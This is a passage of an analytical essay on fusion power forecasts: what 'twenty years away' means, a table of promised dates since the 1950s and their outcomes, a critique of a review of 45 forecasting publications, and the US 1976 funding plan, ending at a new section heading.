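# Do fusion's missed dates give a usable base rate for judging new fusion claims?

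## What does it mean to say that fusion power is twenty years away?

Nuclear fusion joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one, releasing a large amount of energy. It powers the sun and other stars, and fusion power means electricity from the same process on Earth. Physicists have worked towards it since the 1950s. Researchers, governments and companies have given many dates for its arrival and continue to give new ones, but no fusion plant has produced more electricity than it consumes. *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (Marshall, 2026) puts the industry's fundraising since 2021 at $14.2 billion and describes the technology as still unproven at commercial scale.

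### Hot, dense and confined

The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei fuse to form helium and a neutron, an uncharged particle that carries away most of the energy. An anonymous plasma physicist explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), a review of a popular book on fusion, that one of these reactions releases roughly a million times as much energy as one chemical reaction in a flame.

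Both nuclei carry a positive charge, so they repel each other and fuse only if they collide very fast. For nuclei in a gas to move that fast, the gas must be very hot. In the sun, gravity helps by squeezing the core. Without that squeeze, the fuel has to be hotter than the sun, at over 100 million degrees Celsius, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's explainer *What is Nuclear Fusion?* At such temperatures, electrons come loose from their atoms and the gas becomes a plasma, a cloud of charged particles.

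*Fusion Energy*, an introduction from ITER, the international project building a very large experimental machine in southern France, lists two conditions for fusion besides heat. The plasma must be dense enough for its nuclei to collide often, and it must stay together long enough for them to do so before the heat leaks away. Physicists multiply temperature, density and confinement time to get the triple product. Lawson's criterion gives the value this product must exceed before fusion can keep pace with the heat losses. A machine can therefore make up for a low value of one quantity with a high value of another, and the two main approaches to fusion do this in opposite ways.

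One approach uses magnets to keep the fusion plasma away from solid walls, because plasma that touches a wall either vaporises the wall or goes cold. Charged particles spiral around magnetic field lines and do not move freely across them, so engineers bend the field into a doughnut and let the particles circulate inside it. In a curved field the particles drift slowly outwards, and the field lines have to twist as they go round to cancel the drift. A tokamak, the most thoroughly studied design, gets the twist from an electric current that runs through the plasma. The plasma is nearly a million times thinner than air, so the machine has to hold the plasma's heat for a comparatively long time.

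The other approach uses lasers and extreme density. Its leading machine is the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) describes how a shot works. NIF's 192 laser beams enter a hollow cylinder about a centimetre long and heat its inner walls to more than 3 million degrees. The walls give off X-rays, which blast away the surface of a two-millimetre capsule inside the cylinder. As the surface flies outwards, the rest of the shell rushes inwards and crushes the frozen fuel at its centre. Only the fuel's own inertia holds it in place, and the burn is over in a fraction of a billionth of a second. If the shot goes well, the newly made helium nuclei heat the fuel around them and set off more fusion before the fuel flies apart.

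### Five milestones

A machine can do all of this and still be far from supplying a town with electricity. Getting there takes at least five separate achievements, and people have used the word "fusion" for each.

| Milestone | What has to happen | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific gain (Q) above 1 | The fuel releases more fusion energy than the machine delivers to it | Reached with lasers in December 2022; not yet reached with magnets |
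| Facility gain above 1 | The fusion energy exceeds all the energy that the facility draws | Not reached |
| Net electricity | A fusion plant produces more electricity than the whole plant consumes | Not reached |
| Demonstration plant, or pilot plant | A first plant sends net electricity to the grid, without having to make money | None exists |
| Commercial plant | A plant sells electricity at a price that buyers will pay without special support | None exists |

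The shot that passed the first milestone also shows how far apart the first two are. It took place on 5 December 2022, ten years after the date NIF's researchers originally had in mind, according to Physics World. The US Department of Energy's *DOE National Laboratory Makes History by Achieving Fusion Ignition* (2022) reports that the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) to the target and the fuel released 3.15 MJ. Those figures give a Q of about 1.5 under the laser-fusion convention, which counts all the laser light that arrives at the target, though purists would count only the energy that reaches the fuel capsule. The output was enough heat to bring about nine litres of water to the boil.

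Making those 2.05 MJ of light took far more than 2.05 MJ of electricity. Mark Herrmann, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's programme director for weapons physics, gave the amount as about 300 MJ in Rev's *Nuclear Fusion Breakthrough Panel Discussion Transcript* (2022). The laboratory's description of the power supply gives nearly 330 MJ for each shot. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) gives 422 MJ without explaining the difference, and the laboratory's own numbers seem better. On any of the three figures, the fusion energy was about one per cent of the electricity or a little less.

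That one per cent does not measure how far laser fusion is from a power plant. Herrmann said in the same discussion that NIF's designers had wanted as much laser energy as they could get and had not tried for efficiency; the facility exists mainly to support the upkeep of American nuclear weapons, and newer lasers would waste less. It is much more common, though, to make the result sound closer to a power plant than it is. The headline "more energy out than in" is true of the target but wrong by a factor of about a hundred for the building. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported at the time that the speakers at the announcement were careful about this, and none of them presented the result as a simple path to usable energy.

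NIF has improved since. Its record shot, on 7 April 2025, produced 8.6 MJ of fusion energy from 2.08 MJ of laser energy, a Q of 4.13. That is still less than three per cent of the 330 MJ of electricity the facility drew. *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* (2025), a paper on the machine the company Pacific Fusion plans to build, gives NIF a facility gain of 0.016, which is between the values for the 2022 and 2025 shots. Pacific Fusion aims for a facility gain above 1.

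A plant with a facility gain of exactly 1 would still generate less than half of the electricity it used, because fusion energy comes out mostly as heat and a steam turbine turns less than half of its heat into electricity. A power plant would also have to sustain its output. NIF fires between one and three times a day, but Arianna Gleason of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory says in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* that a laser power plant would need about ten shots a second, nearly 300,000 times NIF's best daily rate. Magnetic machines also have trouble sustaining output. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, though perhaps in bursts of no more than 20 seconds, which would be too short to be useful to a grid operator.

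Tritium fuel is rare, so most designs call for the plant to make its own by letting neutrons from the reaction strike lithium. So far researchers have done this only in the laboratory. The parts nearest the plasma have to survive years of heat and radiation, and a single failure there could shut a plant for months. Even if a demonstration plant solves these problems regardless of cost, a commercial plant still has to solve them cheaply enough to compete with other sources of power.

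As of late 2026, the field has passed only the first of the five milestones, and only one machine, NIF, has done it. Tammy Ma, who leads Livermore's fusion energy institute, told Gizmodo in May that NIF had achieved ignition ten times (physicists use "ignition" in more than one sense, but they agree about the energy figures). *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026), a review article from April, also treats lasers as the only approach to have passed this milestone. The next machine to pass it may be SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is completing in Massachusetts. In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, posted on the company's blog at the end of August, Shankland (2026) wrote that SPARC would start operating "in coming months" and that its design allows for a Q above 10. The blog uses "net fusion energy" to mean a Q above 1. The term is accurate, but a newspaper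 reader could easily take it to mean electricity.

A statement that fusion is twenty years away is incomplete until the speaker names the milestone. According to TechSpot, Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it consumes by the late 2030s. He expects about ten years of testing after that and thinks a commercial reactor is more likely around the middle of the century. Counting from 2026, he could truthfully say that fusion is twelve years away or that it is twenty-five years away. The physicist who wrote for Astral Codex Ten used an earlier milestone, counting fusion as achieved once a machine held a Q above 5 steadily or repeated it every second. That definition does not require the machine to generate any electricity.

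### The joke

Most people who know anything about fusion forecasts have heard that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. The earliest printed example in *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, Popik's page on the history of the saying, dates from 1990. In it, Robert Park, a physicist at the University of Maryland, told *BusinessWeek* that people had been saying this, and added, "Except now, it seems to be 60 years away." Popik traces the form to an older quip that Brazil is the country of the future and always will be.

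Gizmodo looked for the origin of the joke but couldn't find it. It did find one researcher's account from the 1960s that put fusion 50 years away, and a 1986 conference panel that put it 25 to 30 years away. Both sound more like sincere estimates than jokes, and the joke may have started with estimates like these.

The number of years has varied. *On Fire for Fusion*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of an article from 1996, gives twenty, and a 2006 newsgroup post that Popik quotes gives forty. A reader who put questions to MIT fusion researchers in 2012, in Slashdot's *MIT Fusion Researchers Answer Your Questions*, gave fifty.

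The joke that fusion is always thirty years away implies that the expected date recedes by one year every year, as it would with any other fixed number. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, a letter to *Physics Today* after sixty years around the field, recalled that the reactor was ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, twenty years away when they were twenty, and so on. On that pattern, the expected date recedes by two years every year. Shutaro Takeda of Kyoto University, who reviewed 45 publications from 1985 to 2022, told Gizmodo that the typical estimate of the time remaining had shrunk from 28.3 years to 17.8 over about two decades, which means the expected date slipped by nine or ten years in twenty. Takeda's figure deserves more weight because it comes from documents, while Turchi was recalling briefings, even though Takeda also co-founded a fusion company.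 The shorter estimates show that expectations have changed, but not that the latest ones are correct.

The researchers at MIT objected to the joke for a different reason. They took it to imply that the field had made no progress, which they called "simply not true". They have a good case. Between 1970 and 2000 the best triple product rose about a hundred-thousandfold, doubling every 1.8 years, according to Astral Codex Ten. Then the improvement stalled, because physicists had done what they could with medium-sized machines and no country would pay for a large one alone. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have expected a commercial reactor in 2005, so a forecast based on real progress could still get the date wrong.

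### Two questions

The joke is also a rough statistical argument that a new date will be missed because earlier ones were. This kind of argument uses a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of similar past cases, taken as a starting estimate for a new case. The set of past cases is called the reference class. Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks, and four of the builder's last twenty kitchens were ready by the promised date. Those twenty kitchens are the reference class, and the base rate for finishing on time is 20 per cent. A more cautious customer might look at every kitchen in town, or only at the large ones, and get a different percentage. Arithmetic cannot settle which reference class is the right one, and much of the disagreement about fusion is over that choice.

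The customer may want to know how informative the promise of six weeks is. If the builder says six weeks to everybody, whether the job is a single cupboard or a whole new room, the customer learns nothing about this kitchen from it. The customer may also want to know whether the kitchen will be working by Christmas. That question can have a good answer even when the promise is uninformative, because the builder may have finished all twenty kitchens, most of them within four months, despite a very poor record of meeting promised dates.

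No fusion plant has yet produced net electricity, and every predicted date for it that has come due has failed. That record is direct evidence about how reliable such dates are. It is much weaker evidence about when fusion will arrive, because the last failed date before a success looks the same as the earlier failures. Even if a promise of net electricity by 2035 tells us nothing, 2035 remains possible, and its probability has to be estimated from other evidence. Someone who hears in 2026 that fusion is twenty years away, and who has established that the speaker means net electricity, still has to ask how much the statement should change an estimate of when it will arrive. How likely a plant is to produce net electricity by 2046 is a separate question, which would need an answer even if nobody had ever promised a date.

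## What dates have been promised since the 1950s, and what became of them?

Physicists began to give dates for fusion power almost as soon as governments began to fund it. The Soviet and American programmes both started in 1951. *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), describes the series of three machines that the Princeton physicist Lyman Spitzer planned for the American programme. Model A would test whether a magnetic field could hold a plasma at a million degrees, Model B would be larger, and Model C would reach 100 million degrees and in effect be a prototype power reactor. Spitzer expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible and, if it was, to have Model C running within a decade.

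This forecast was conditional, meaning it applied only if a stated condition was met. Model A's plasma reached about half the temperature Spitzer had hoped for and leaked away much faster than theory predicted. Princeton built Model C anyway, but its plasma reached only one million degrees, for a thousandth of a second, and in 1970 the laboratory converted the machine into a tokamak.

Spitzer's schedule was less wild than it looks now. Nobody yet knew that hot plasma would be much harder to manage than uranium, and physicists had built a fission reactor four years after the discovery of fission and developed the hydrogen bomb in less than three years.

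### Geneva and ZETA

The best-known early date comes from Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva in August 1955. In his speech, reprinted by the IAEA (2008), he said, "I venture to predict that a method will be found" for releasing fusion energy in a controlled manner "within the next two decades". That made 1975 his target date, the date by which a speaker says something will have happened.

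Bhabha spoke of a method, not a power plant, but TIME's *The Atomic Future* (1955) reported a prediction of useful electric power by 1975. The magazine was not simply exaggerating, since Bhabha told doubtful colleagues that the forecast was conservative. TIME's *Monster Conference* (1958) reported that at the second Geneva conference Bhabha stood by the forecast of fusion electricity 20 years from 1955. According to Modern Power Systems, when someone at a press meeting there asked how long the work would now take, the answer was "Twenty minus two", although three years had passed.

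There was no fusion electricity in 1975. *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) nevertheless calls Bhabha's prediction correct "in a certain sense", because by then Soviet tokamaks had heated a plasma to about ten million degrees and laboratories elsewhere had taken up the design. That is generous, since Bhabha also said that finding the method would solve the world's energy problem forever, and the tokamaks of 1975 had not done so. Bhabha was 47 years early if the method only had to release more energy than went into the fuel, and the prediction has still not come true if it had to make electricity.

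Others at the 1955 conference were more careful. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fusion a long-range project and expected uranium to remain the standard reactor fuel for some time. According to Power Magazine, when the commission announced its research programme in the 1950s, it put commercial fusion 25 years away, which means around 1980.

In January 1958 British scientists at Harwell announced that ZETA, a large doughnut-shaped machine, had heated its gas to five million degrees and was giving off neutrons, a possible sign of fusion. John Cockcroft, who presented the machine to the press, was "90% certain" that at least some of the neutrons came from fusion. TIME's *Toward H-Power* quotes him as saying that producing electricity would take at least ten years, that it might take 50, and that "Twenty plus is about the most reasonable guess."

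*The story of 'Britain's Sputnik'* (Pease, 2008) reports that most newspapers printed the figure of 20 years, under headlines such as "To Britain - a Sun is Born". ITER's *The "doughnut method" and the Perhapstron* describes a more cautious article, published in a general-interest magazine in the same weeks, which warned that final control of fusion "might still be a lifetime away".

The claim about the neutrons was proved wrong within months. ITER's *Back to the future* explains that they came from gas that had escaped the magnetic field and touched the metal casing. People usually remember ZETA for this mistake, but Cockcroft's forecast is more interesting. It had a range of forty years, and he had chosen the long end with some care. He was cautious by the standards of that January, yet no plant had come close by 2008, the fiftieth year.

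By September, when the three nuclear powers compared their formerly secret work at the second Geneva conference, forecasts had become more cautious. Peter Thonemann, who led the ZETA team, thought it might well take ten years to reach break-even, where fusion gives out as much energy as goes in, and at least ten more to find out whether an economic power station was practicable. Cockcroft agreed with both figures in the closing summary. An internal IAEA memorandum from the same month described industrial fusion as "very far away", if any of the existing lines of research were to succeed at all.

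Edward Teller, the American weapons physicist, made a bad forecast and a good one in consecutive paragraphs of *Peaceful Uses of Fusion* (1958). The bad one, now 68 years old, was that it would take "several more years" to construct a machine that produced more electric energy than it consumed. Teller then explained why such a machine would still not be a useful power station. Radiation would keep people away from it, so all repairs would have to be done by remote control. Neutrons would change the properties of the materials, and the inner surfaces would get hotter than anything in a fission reactor. The good forecast was that the cost might therefore rule out economic use before the end of the twentieth century.

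Teller's forecast about cost is a not-before date, a date before which the speaker says an event will not happen, although he softened it with a "may". It has held, for reasons that still worry engineers. Later writers have not always given Teller credit. In the foreword to the IAEA's booklet, Werner Burkart reverses the forecast. He writes that Teller predicted fusion would be usable before 2000 and that the participants at Geneva knew better.

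### From the tokamak to the start-ups

In February 1968, David Rose, a pioneer of fusion reactor engineering at MIT, told *Science News* that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might need another 20 to 30 years to reach the power grid. Those estimates would have put fusion on the grid between 1993 and 2003. The magazine's headline, "Power within 30 years", left off the last five years of that range. Temming reprints the item in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*.

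Later in 1968 the Soviet Union reported the tokamak results that changed the field, and the next year a British team confirmed them with a better temperature measurement. Richard Post, who worked on magnetic fusion at Livermore, then forecast in *Fusion* (Post, 1971) that the first applications would come in the 1980s and that the economic side would be "in full swing by 1990". Three years earlier, before the tokamak results, Rose had put the first connection to the grid in 1993 at the earliest. The results had brought the forecast date forward by perhaps a decade.

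Post supported this with results from the Soviet T-3 tokamak, which had held a plasma at ten million degrees for about ten milliseconds, within a factor of three of the best that theory allowed. Earlier machines had lost their plasma so fast that some physicists suspected a law of nature made the loss unavoidable. In a doughnut-shaped machine, the time a particle takes to leak out grows with the square of the machine's size, so if a design leaked somewhat too fast, engineers could build it bigger. Post thought that even a tenfold shortfall would not be much of a worry. Most of the engineering problems, apart from heating the plasma and protecting the wall, seemed to him to be ones that the space and fission programmes had already faced.

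Post called these the predictions of an optimist, "but I hope not those of a fool". He made them conditional on plasma physics going well over the next five years and on a growing research budget. The official US plans of 1976 to 1990 also made their dates conditional on funding. Post ended by saying there was no reason to wait for "our grandchildren to finish the job". Modern Power Systems has a story about a dinner of leading fusion researchers late in the century, at which someone proposed the toast "May your children live to see fusion power" and two of the others quietly changed "children" to "grandchildren".

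Harold Furth, director of the Princeton laboratory, made the most clearly conditional forecast. *Fusion*, a history of the field (Herman, 1990), quotes him as having "no question" that a working reactor was possible by 2000 if Martians were attacking and "money were no object". Those conditions were never met, so the forecast cannot be counted as wrong.

Meanwhile, some people inside the field had become sceptics. Lawrence Lidsky left fusion in the early 1980s after about twenty years and published "The Trouble with Fusion" in 1983. Stacey (1999), in *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion*, quotes its central claim: "Even if the fusion program produces a reactor, no one will want it." Lidsky accepted that physicists might well get deuterium and tritium to burn, but he argued that the neutrons would damage the reactor's structure and make it radioactive, and that a reactor built to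 cope with this would be large, complicated, expensive and unreliable. Robert Hirsch, who had pushed the American programme towards large tokamaks in the 1970s, came to a similar view of them in 1985.

Stacey, a fusion engineer, defended fusion with a detailed answer to Lidsky. For example, Lidsky had put the minimum radius of the reactor's inner wall at three metres, but by 1999 about one metre looked feasible. Stacey still agreed that complexity remained an issue, and projected that in the middle of the 21st century electricity from a tokamak would cost about 50 per cent more than electricity from an advanced fission reactor. Lidsky's claim has no date and nobody has built the reactor that would test it, so it is neither a success nor a failure, and it is too early to list Lidsky among the forecasters who were proved right.

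Other cautious estimates were about how long fusion would take to matter once it worked. In 1979 the US government's auditors, the GAO, reported that fusion would take at least about two decades from the start of commercialisation to contribute significantly to the nation's energy. Around 2008 Chris Llewellyn-Smith, then chairman of ITER's council, expected fusion to take "considerably more than thirty years" to be ready for large-scale rollout.

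Short dates returned with private money. Fabius Maximus' blog post *The bright light of fusion might burn away climate doomsters' fears* (2018) quotes an October 2014 announcement in which the aerospace company Lockheed Martin said it could develop and deploy a compact reactor "in as little as ten years". The company expected to design, build and test each version in less than a year because the machine was so small. In August 2015, MIT researchers said a compact tokamak with improved magnets might take "as little as a decade" (Phys.org, quoted by Popik).

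Read strictly, "as little as" ten years gives only the earliest possible date, and the claim would still be true if the work took forty. Hardly anyone reads a press release that strictly, and a company that puts ten years in its announcement presumably wants readers to remember that number. The two ten-year periods ended in 2024 and 2025 without either reactor.

### Fifteen statements and their outcomes

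The table below is a hand-picked sample of statements about a working reactor, break-even, electricity or commercial use whose wording, or a close report of it, survives in a document. It is meant to cover every period and include both cautious and bold speakers. It leaves out the official US plans and dates for particular experimental machines, except Spitzer's Model C, which was meant to be a prototype power reactor. Three of the later quotations come from a collection in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023). The share of misses in the table is not a base rate, because famous statements are easier to find than forgotten ones, and a statement often becomes famous by being wrong.

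| Speaker and year | Event | Date implied | Hedge or condition | Position in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyman Spitzer, 1951 | Prototype power reactor running | About 1961 | If smaller machines showed that fusion was possible | Model C reached 1 million degrees, not 100 million | IFP |
| Homi Bhabha, 1955 | "A method" of controlled release; in 1958, fusion electricity | 1975 | None | No electricity yet | IAEA, TIME |
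| John Cockcroft, January 1958 | Practical fusion power | 1978 or somewhat later | Anywhere from 1968 to 2008 | No plant yet | TIME |
| Peter Thonemann, September 1958 | Break-even | 1968 | "May well" take ten years | Lasers passed it in 2022; magnets have not | IAEA |
| Edward Teller, 1958 | Machine with net electricity | 1960s | "Several more years" | None yet | Teller |
| Edward Teller, 1958 | Economic use | Not before 2000 | "May not" be possible sooner | Held | Teller |
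| David Rose, 1968 | Fusion power on the grid | 1993 to 2003 | "Might take" that long | None yet | Temming |
| Richard Post, 1971 | First applications, then full use | 1980s, then 1990 | Growing budgets and five good years of physics | None yet | Post |
| Lawrence Lidsky, 1983 | A deuterium-tritium reactor that nobody wants | None | If the programme produces a reactor at all | Untested | Stacey |
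| John Holdren and colleagues, 1989 | Large-scale commercial use | Not before 2015, probably 2030 or later | "Probably" for the later date | Held so far | Takeda and colleagues |
| Harold Furth, about 1990 | Working reactor | 2000 | If money were no object | Condition never met | Herman |
| Stephen Dean, 2005 | Demonstration plant operating | 2025 | Described as a target | None yet | Takeda and colleagues |
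| Chris Llewellyn-Smith, about 2008 | Large-scale use | Well after 2038 | None | Not yet due | Modern Power Systems |
| Lockheed Martin, 2014 | Compact reactor deployed | 2024 | "As little as" ten years | None yet | Fabius Maximus |
| H. Hornfeld, 2016 | Commercial fusion electricity | 2026 | "Probably" | None yet | Takeda and colleagues |

Ten of the fifteen statements gave a target date that has now arrived, and all ten missed, if Bhabha's counts as a prediction of electricity. Only the event Thonemann predicted has happened since, 54 years late and in a kind of machine that did not exist in 1958. The other nine still have not happened, so their final delays are unknown.

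The not-before dates did better, but a not-before date cannot fail until fusion power arrives. Teller's forecast would be equally correct if fusion power had arrived in 2001 or if it never arrives. The success of the cautious forecasts therefore confirms that fusion was slow, but tells us little about when that will change. Holdren's committee made a more testable forecast, since its "probably 2030" would look poor if a large commercial fleet were operating in 2028.

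The target dates in the table ranged from a few years to 35 years ahead, so they don't support the idea that fusion is always thirty years away either. Some of the shortest came just after real advances. Post wrote after the tokamak results, and the MIT group had better magnets. The speakers were mostly right about the advance but overestimated how much of the remaining work it had done.

### The review of 45 publications

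Fifteen chosen statements can't show how the usual expectation changed over time. Takeda and colleagues tried to measure this change. They searched Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar for terms such as "nuclear fusion" together with phrases such as "years away", then followed up related sources. After screening titles, abstracts and full texts, they had 45 publications. They give the period covered as 1985 to 2022, though the earliest publication is from 1986. They prioritized journal articles but also included technical reports, conference papers and opinion pieces.

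The researchers took the predicted number of years until fusion from each publication, using the midpoint where there was a range. They classified each prediction as referring to a demonstration plant or to the first commercial plant, judging from context where the text was unclear. Some publications contained more than one prediction, so there are 23 for demonstration plants and 26 for commercial plants.

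They fitted each group with a straight line, which assumes that expectations changed at a steady rate, and a curve, which allows them to get worse and then better. On the curves, the expected wait for a demonstration plant peaked at 29.2 years in 2006, and the expected wait for a commercial plant peaked at 53.0 years in 2001.

The paper's conclusion gives four values for the wait until a demonstration plant: 19.3 years in 1992, 28.3 in 2002, 27.8 in 2012 and 17.8 in 2022. These are points on the fitted curve, and adding each wait to its year gives a calendar date.

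| Year | Years away, on the curve | Calendar date implied | Change in that date over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 | |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 | 19 years later |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 | 9 or 10 years later |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 | None |

(Counting from 2023, when the paper came out, makes each date about a year later.)

Takeda and colleagues conclude that the saying that fusion is always thirty years away is "proven wrong, technically speaking", and that progress is accelerating. The calendar dates suggest a more modest conclusion. In the 1990s the expected date slipped by almost two years for each year that passed, and in the following decade by about one. Between 2012 and 2022 it stopped slipping, which was unusual for the field, and the wait shrank by ten years.

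Simple averages give the same result as the curve. The three entries for demonstration plants from 2010 to 2012 average 29 years away, and the eleven from 2020 to 2022 average 19. Both averages imply a date within about a year of 2040. Three entries are very few, though, and the eleven are not independent, since several repeat the same few official ambitions for a plant around 2040. Extending the curve past its data would also be a mistake, because it falls to zero in about 2031, nine years before the date implied by its 2022 value.

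### Faults in the review

The straight lines are weak evidence of any trend. For demonstration plants the expected wait falls by 2.5 years per decade, with a p-value of 0.21, and for commercial plants by 4.3 years per decade, with a p-value of 0.17. A p-value is the probability of getting a trend at least this strong by luck if there were no real one, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. (One sentence of the paper attaches these two slopes to the wrong kinds of plant. The sentence after it and the paper's table have them the right way round.)

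The curves are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004. Takeda and colleagues also point out that the curves fit the data more closely than the straight lines, but adding a term to a straight line can never worsen its fit, so a closer fit alone proves little.

A more worrying problem is that much depends on single entries. Only one of the 23 numbers for a demonstration plant is from before 2000. It comes from a 1989 Livermore report, which contains the words "Fusion energy was 10 or 20 years away". Because the verb is in the past tense, this may not be a forecast made in 1989 at all. Yet the claim that fusion was 19.3 years away in 1992 and the apparent optimism at the left-hand end of the curve both rest almost entirely on this sentence.

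Leaving that entry out strengthens the paper's main claim. A straight line fitted to the other 22 numbers falls by nearly six years per decade, with a p-value of about 0.02, so the published wait for a first plant has probably become shorter since 2000. But the wait shrank more slowly than time passed, so the expected date still slipped by about four years per decade over the whole period.

Many of the entries are not forecasts. The search terms included "always years", so they also picked up the joke that fusion is always some number of years away. Takeda and colleagues knew this and counted the jokes anyway, on the assumption that an author who repeats a number probably believes it. That assumption is wrong for a 2011 book by Francis Chen, which was counted as a forecast of 50 years even though it set out "to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away". The data also include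 the 1986 panel that seemed to have made a sincere estimate of 25 to 30 years, but the panel said commercial fusion "always seems to be" that far off, which sounds more like the joke than an estimate.

This matters most for commercial plants. In the review's data, the joke that fusion is always N years away put N at fifty from 1996 to 2011, forty in 2014 and 2015, and thirty from 2018 to 2020. So part of the growing confidence shown by the curve comes from a change in the joke's wording. That may reflect a real change of mood, but it is poor evidence about engineering schedules.

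Other entries have plainer problems:

- One book's statement that a plant could supply the grid "within 30 years" appears twice, for the editions of 2005 and 2012. The authors of the book left the sentence alone, and the date it implied moved by seven years.
- A date of 2035 at the earliest for a burning plasma, one heated mainly by its own fusion, counts as 15 years to a demonstration plant, although a burning plasma need not produce any electricity.
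- An article from 2021 about a company that hoped to have reactors for sale in the early 2030s counts as 19 years, which would be 2040.
- Several statements of the form "at least 25 years" count as if the authors had expected fusion in exactly 25.

Takeda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not design a systematic search and that such statements often reflect opinion more than assessment. The outlook for a first plant began to improve at about the time private companies appeared, but the researchers do not think their data can show whether the companies sped up progress or benefited from it.

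The review's gap before 1985 is a bigger problem than any of these errors, because the boldest promises came in those earlier decades. Researchers had predicted similarly short waits at least twice. Bhabha predicted 20 years in 1955 and Post predicted less than 20 in 1971, and both dates passed without a plant. On the review's evidence alone, a wait of 17.8 years would look like a new level of confidence.

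The review also measures only how hopeful people were when they wrote, and never compares a forecast with what happened. A steady or shrinking predicted wait could therefore mean either that researchers had learned to forecast better or that a new group had begun to make the same mistake.

### A wait as old as the field

Turchi recalled that the expected wait for fusion always equalled the age of the field, and described this as a problem in which "the only time scale is the elapsed time". Turchi thought a commercially viable reactor could be more than 50 years away.

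The dated statements fit Turchi's rule in one period but not in others. Counting from 1951, the field was four years old when Bhabha said 20 years and 17 years old when Rose said 25 to 35, so both forecasts were far too long for the rule. Post's was a little too short. The commercial forecasts from 1996 to 2006 that Takeda and colleagues collected average 52 years, which was also the field's average age when they were published. Some of that agreement is accidental, since several of the entries are the fifty-year joke. The commercial forecasts from 2018 to 2022 no longer fit, averaging 28 years when the field was about 70 years old.

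Turchi's rule is therefore a fair description of the 1990s and early 2000s, which someone with sixty years in the field may have remembered as the whole story. Turchi's explanation for the rule is more useful than the rule itself. It suggests that until a technology gets beyond its exploratory stage, there are too few hard facts to base a date on, so people rely on enthusiasm instead. People once made the same thirty-year joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. Its engineers could build and test one thruster after another quickly, so they soon had a rate of progress to measure. Fusion machines have mostly been too large and expensive for that. Turchi, who signed the letter from a firm called Compact Fusion Systems, sees some hope in smaller and cheaper ones.

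Future publications will show fairly soon which of the two patterns holds. If researchers really expect a first plant near 2040, those writing in 2032 should put it about eight years away. Under Turchi's rule, they would put it eighty years away.

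## Were the missed dates conditional on money that never came?

Fusion researchers' standard reply to this record is that the dates depended on money that governments never provided. Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, gives the current version in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*. He writes that for much of the time fusion "was funded at a sub-critical level", and that the American programme stagnated for twenty years because nobody was investing enough to solve all the problems. On this view, many of the missed dates should not count as wrong because, like Harold Furth's date of 2000, they depended on a condition that was never met.

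The claim that the missed dates depended on money that never came is easiest to check for the United States, where officials wrote down in 1976 how much money they wanted and which dates it would let them meet.

### The plan of 1976

The dates in the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) depended on funding. The planners did not know what budget they would get, since need, national intent and funding "are finally decided by others". They therefore drew up five versions of the programme, called Logics, which moved at different paces. The costs below are totals from 1978 until the demonstration reactor starts up, and the yearly averages are calculated from them.

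| Logic | Pace | Demonstration reactor | Total cost (billions of 1978 dollars) | Average per year (millions of 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | No date | None given | None given |
| II | Moderate growth; new projects wait for money | 2005 | 16.2 | 580 |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 | 740 |
| IV | Accelerated | 1993 | 14.8 | 920 |
| V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | 20.1 | 1,550 |

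The planners summed this up as roughly $15 billion for a reactor between 1993 and 2005, depending on early funding and progress. Their reference case, Logic III, gave a date of 1998.

Spending more each year made the whole programme cheaper, up to a point, because the reactor started sooner and the government paid the laboratories' running costs for fewer years. Those running costs made up $10.1 billion of the $16.2 billion total on Logic II. The machines cost about the same on Logics II, III and IV.

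Money was also only one of the conditions. Under Logic III, the tokamak programme would build four large machines: the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), starting in 1981; a machine to test ignition or prototype a power reactor in 1985; an experimental reactor with net electricity in 1991; and the demonstration reactor in 1998. The planners would review the physics and engineering in 1979, before committing to the second machine. Still under Logic III, they put the demonstration reactor in 1995 on optimistic assumptions and in 2005 on pessimistic ones. If the results were poor, they would reassess the tokamak in 1982. So the date could move by ten years or more even if Congress paid in full, which people who blame funding for the delay tend to leave out.

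For Logic I, the planners warned that "a practical fusion power system might never be built". Later accounts often shorten this warning to a flat prediction, "Fusion Never". Steger (2021), a blogger, quotes a *New Yorker* article that attributes those two words to the 1976 study. In the same article, Steven Cowley says the United States had spent close to "the maximum amount you could spend in order to never get there". The phrase "Fusion Never" seems to be a later addition. It does not appear in the plan's chapter on the Logics, where the planners also wrote that Logic I would put a demonstration reactor "far out in time".

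### What happened to the plan

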